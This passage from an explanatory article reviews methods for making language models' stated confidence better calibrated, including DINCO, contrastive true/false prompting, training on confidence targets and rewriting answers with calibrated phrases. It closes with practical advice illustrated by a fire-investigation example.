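| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SimpleQA | 0.409 / 0.617 | 0.170 / 0.748 | 0.088 / 0.762 | 0.079 / 0.697 |

DINCO greatly improved calibration. Extra calls to the model alone don't explain the gain, because DINCO with ten calls was better calibrated than sampling 100 answers from Qwen3-8B. The text-only version's confidence scores were better calibrated than confidence based on repeated sampling, but worse at separating right from wrong answers. An ordinary chatbot user who wants to spot errors might therefore do better to ask the same question several times.

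Rating each rival answer in a separate prompt matters because a model given them all together can make its numbers add up to 100%, which hides the contradiction in its confidence. For all six models in the main results, DINCO had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than a method that asked for several guesses and their probabilities in one reply.

DINCO makes a model's confidence more consistent, but it adds no evidence about which answer is right. It removes inflation that affects all the rival answers equally. Suppose the model gives each of three causes of the fire 60% confidence, which normalizes to 33% each. If a vivid but uninformative story about an arsonist raises arson to 90% and leaves the others at 60%, arson's normalized confidence rises to 43%, so part of the story's effect remains.

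DINCO wouldn't catch a conjunction fallacy either. "Arson" and "arson by the owner" can both be true, so the second claim doesn't count as a rival to the first.

### Comparing a claim under "true" and "false" conditions

Another method starts from token probabilities. A claim may be improbable as text just because it contains a rare name or an unusual phrase. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, try to remove such effects by computing the probability of the same claim twice, once after a prompt that introduces a true statement and once after a prompt that introduces a false one. They call the difference contrastive factual evidence:

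$$E(y) = \log q(y \mid \text{true}) - \log q(y \mid \text{false})$$

$$P(\text{true} \mid y) \approx \sigma\big(E(y) + \alpha\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here y is the claim, q is the probability the model assigns to the claim's text, α is the logarithm of the prior odds that a claim is true, and σ converts the result back into a probability. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, with the model's text probabilities in place of the real likelihoods.

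Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.0006 after the "true" prompt and 0.0002 after the "false" one. The ratio is 3, so if half of all claims are true, this one has a 75% chance of being true. Replacing a common name with a rare one might make both probabilities a thousand times smaller, but the ratio would still be 3, because any error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels.

An error that affects a statement's probability under only one prompt does not cancel out. If a popular misconception usually appears in texts that present it as true, the "true" prompt will make it more probable, and the method will rate it too highly. The same could happen with a coherent false story if coherent accounts are more common in texts that people present as true.

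The researchers tested 24 model versions with up to 14 billion parameters on short true and false statements in eight languages. Contrasting the two probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.631 and 0.603 for each probability alone. Asking the model directly whether the claim was true gave a similar average AUROC (0.694) but a higher average calibration error (0.206, compared with 0.115 for the contrast).

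The calibration result is weaker than it looks, because the published scores divide the log probabilities by the number of tokens. In the example above, a ten-token claim would get 53% instead of 75%. Dividing by length pulls scores towards 50%, and about half of the test statements were true, so a method that always answered 50% would have had an ECE near zero. The Hindi scores had the lowest ECE (0.060) and the worst discrimination (AUROC 0.581).

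Calibration also depended on knowing what share of the claims were true. When Srey and colleagues changed the share of false statements but kept assuming an even split, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. Always answering 50% would produce the same error if 90% of the claims were false. Supplying the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04.

This method uses a likelihood ratio, so it is closer in form to weighing evidence than the other methods that need no further training. But the ratio describes how people write true and false statements, and it doesn't include any new observation about the fire. The tests also used single short facts, not stories.

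### Training a model to state a better number

Developers can also train a model to give more accurate confidence numbers, so that users don't need extra prompts. The main problem is choosing what confidence each training example should show.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model that gave nearly every answer its top confidence. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and used the number of correct answers to set a confidence target between 5% and 95% for each question. The preregistered plan kept only questions where the model's most common answer was correct, to avoid training the model on errors.

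The plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed the questions the model got wrong, and with them nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could learn to write "95%" every time.

In an exploratory follow-up, Cacioli used all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when the same targets were shuffled among the questions, so the improvement depended on matching each target to the right question. But the trained model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Answers given at 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time, and those at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy on trivia remained about 7.5 points below its original level.

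These targets tie confidence to correctness, because counting the right answers requires knowing them. Despite the paper's title, they don't measure self-consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly self-consistent, but its target would be 5%.

Xi and colleagues had a reasoning model answer each trivia question 20 times, replaced its stated confidence with the estimate from the probe described above, and trained a base model from the same family on the edited text. In one example, the model wrongly named York as the first British city to be a European City of Culture. It wrote that it wasn't 100% sure and gave its confidence as 85%, which the researchers changed to 66% both in the reasoning and after the answer.

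An edited number can clash with the words around it, as when "definitely true" stands next to "35%". Another model therefore rated how well the tone, the confidence stated in the reasoning and the final number agreed, and the researchers kept only examples with the top rating. This check makes the report more consistent but carries no information about whether the answer is right. The improvement came mostly from the probe's numbers:

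| Qwen3-14B on three question sets not used in training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| After training with the original numbers | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| After training with the probe's numbers | 0.113 | 0.783 |

The method ties stated confidence to correctness because the probe learned from answers marked right or wrong. But the probe mostly identifies questions the model tends to get right. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.650.

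It also misses errors that the model makes consistently. In a separate multiple-choice test, the model sometimes chose the same wrong answer whatever the order of the options. The probe still gave these answers an average confidence of 67%, and training did not remove the problem.

Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, deliberately allow for such errors in their training targets. If all ten sampled answers are wrong, a model that repeats one answer gets a target of 25%, while a model that gives ten different answers gets 0%. The target reflects how firmly the model holds a belief as well as how often it is right. A calibrated target would be 0% for both models, because neither ever gives the right answer.

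Even so, the method worked better than training on accuracy alone. On two question sets used in training, Llama 3 8B's average ECE fell from 26.5% to 7.5%, compared with 10.2% when the target was the share of right answers. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 27.3%, 7.8% and 14.8%. A target that a model can learn may therefore give better results than a more accurate one that it can't. But this target ties confidence partly to correctness and partly to consistency, so it would reward confidence in a coherent false belief.

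### Changing the words instead of the model

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answers. Their program first estimates confidence, for example from how many of 20 sampled answers agree. It then corrects this estimate using questions with known answers:

$$\mu' = \sigma\big(w \cdot \text{logit}(\mu) + b\big)$$

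Here μ is the original confidence, μ′ is the corrected one, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The program chooses w and b so that the corrected numbers match accuracy on the known questions as closely as possible. With w = 0.5 and b = −0.4, for example, 90% becomes 67%. Finally, the program looks up phrases that readers associate with about 67% confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

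This reduced calibration error by 45 to 59% on average in three question sets when agreement between samples was the starting point. The evidence about human readers is indirect because the "readers" were three small language models. The researchers had also used these models to rate how confident each phrase sounded when building the list, so a phrase the models misread would have looked well chosen both then and in the test. The researchers did check the models' ratings against a set of human ratings.

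Adjusting the confidence number using questions with known answers brings its overall level closer to the model's accuracy. It doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, because the formula keeps answers in the same order of confidence as long as w is positive. Rewriting the answer only expresses the adjusted number in words. This is still more controlled than telling a model to avoid confident phrases, which lowered accuracy in several models.

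### What users and developers can do

Someone who suspects that a detailed story has inflated a model's confidence can ask about the bare claim and the detailed one in separate conversations. If arson gets 30% and arson by the owner gets 40%, at least one number is wrong. Simply lowering the 40% to 30% is a mistake, because we can't tell from the contradiction which number is wrong. It is better to ask how likely it is that the owner set the fire if it was arson. If the answer is also 40%, the detailed claim should get 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. That result still depends on the accuracy of both estimates.

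Consistent probabilities are only weak evidence that a model's confidence is justified. A model that gives arson a probability of 50% and arson by the owner 45% obeys the conjunction rule, but both numbers may be far too high. Asking the model separately about the other possible causes can reveal this, as long as the list includes "something else".

When the suspect detail is in the evidence instead, the user can delete it and ask again. For example, an investigator could remove the mention of the watchman's sandwich from the report, then compare the model's average answers over several runs with and without it. If the answers consistently differed, that would be a reason to trust the shorter version more. But people don't always know which details are uninformative, and removing a relevant fact would make the answer worse.

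For important decisions, the findings support asking for the best arguments against an answer as well as for it. They also support expressing confidence as a number rather than a word such as "probably", or at least stating the range each word covers. A short explanation is less likely than a long one to make readers too confident in an answer, though they may need the longer text to check a calculation or find a source.

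Developers have better options, because they can see token probabilities and activations. They can test whether stated confidence matches accuracy on the kinds of questions their users ask, and correct it if it doesn't. The correction may not work on other questions. When Xi and colleagues fitted a flexible correction to Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on trivia, ECE fell to 0.013 there but was 0.274 on the other question sets.

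None of these methods has been tested on pairs of stories that differ only in how well their uninformative details fit together. Most of their successes are on short factual questions, where researchers can list rival answers and check which one is right. When a model makes the same error every time, resampling the answer, comparing it with rivals and reading the model's activations may all support that error. The user then needs a source outside the model, such as the fire investigator's laboratory report.
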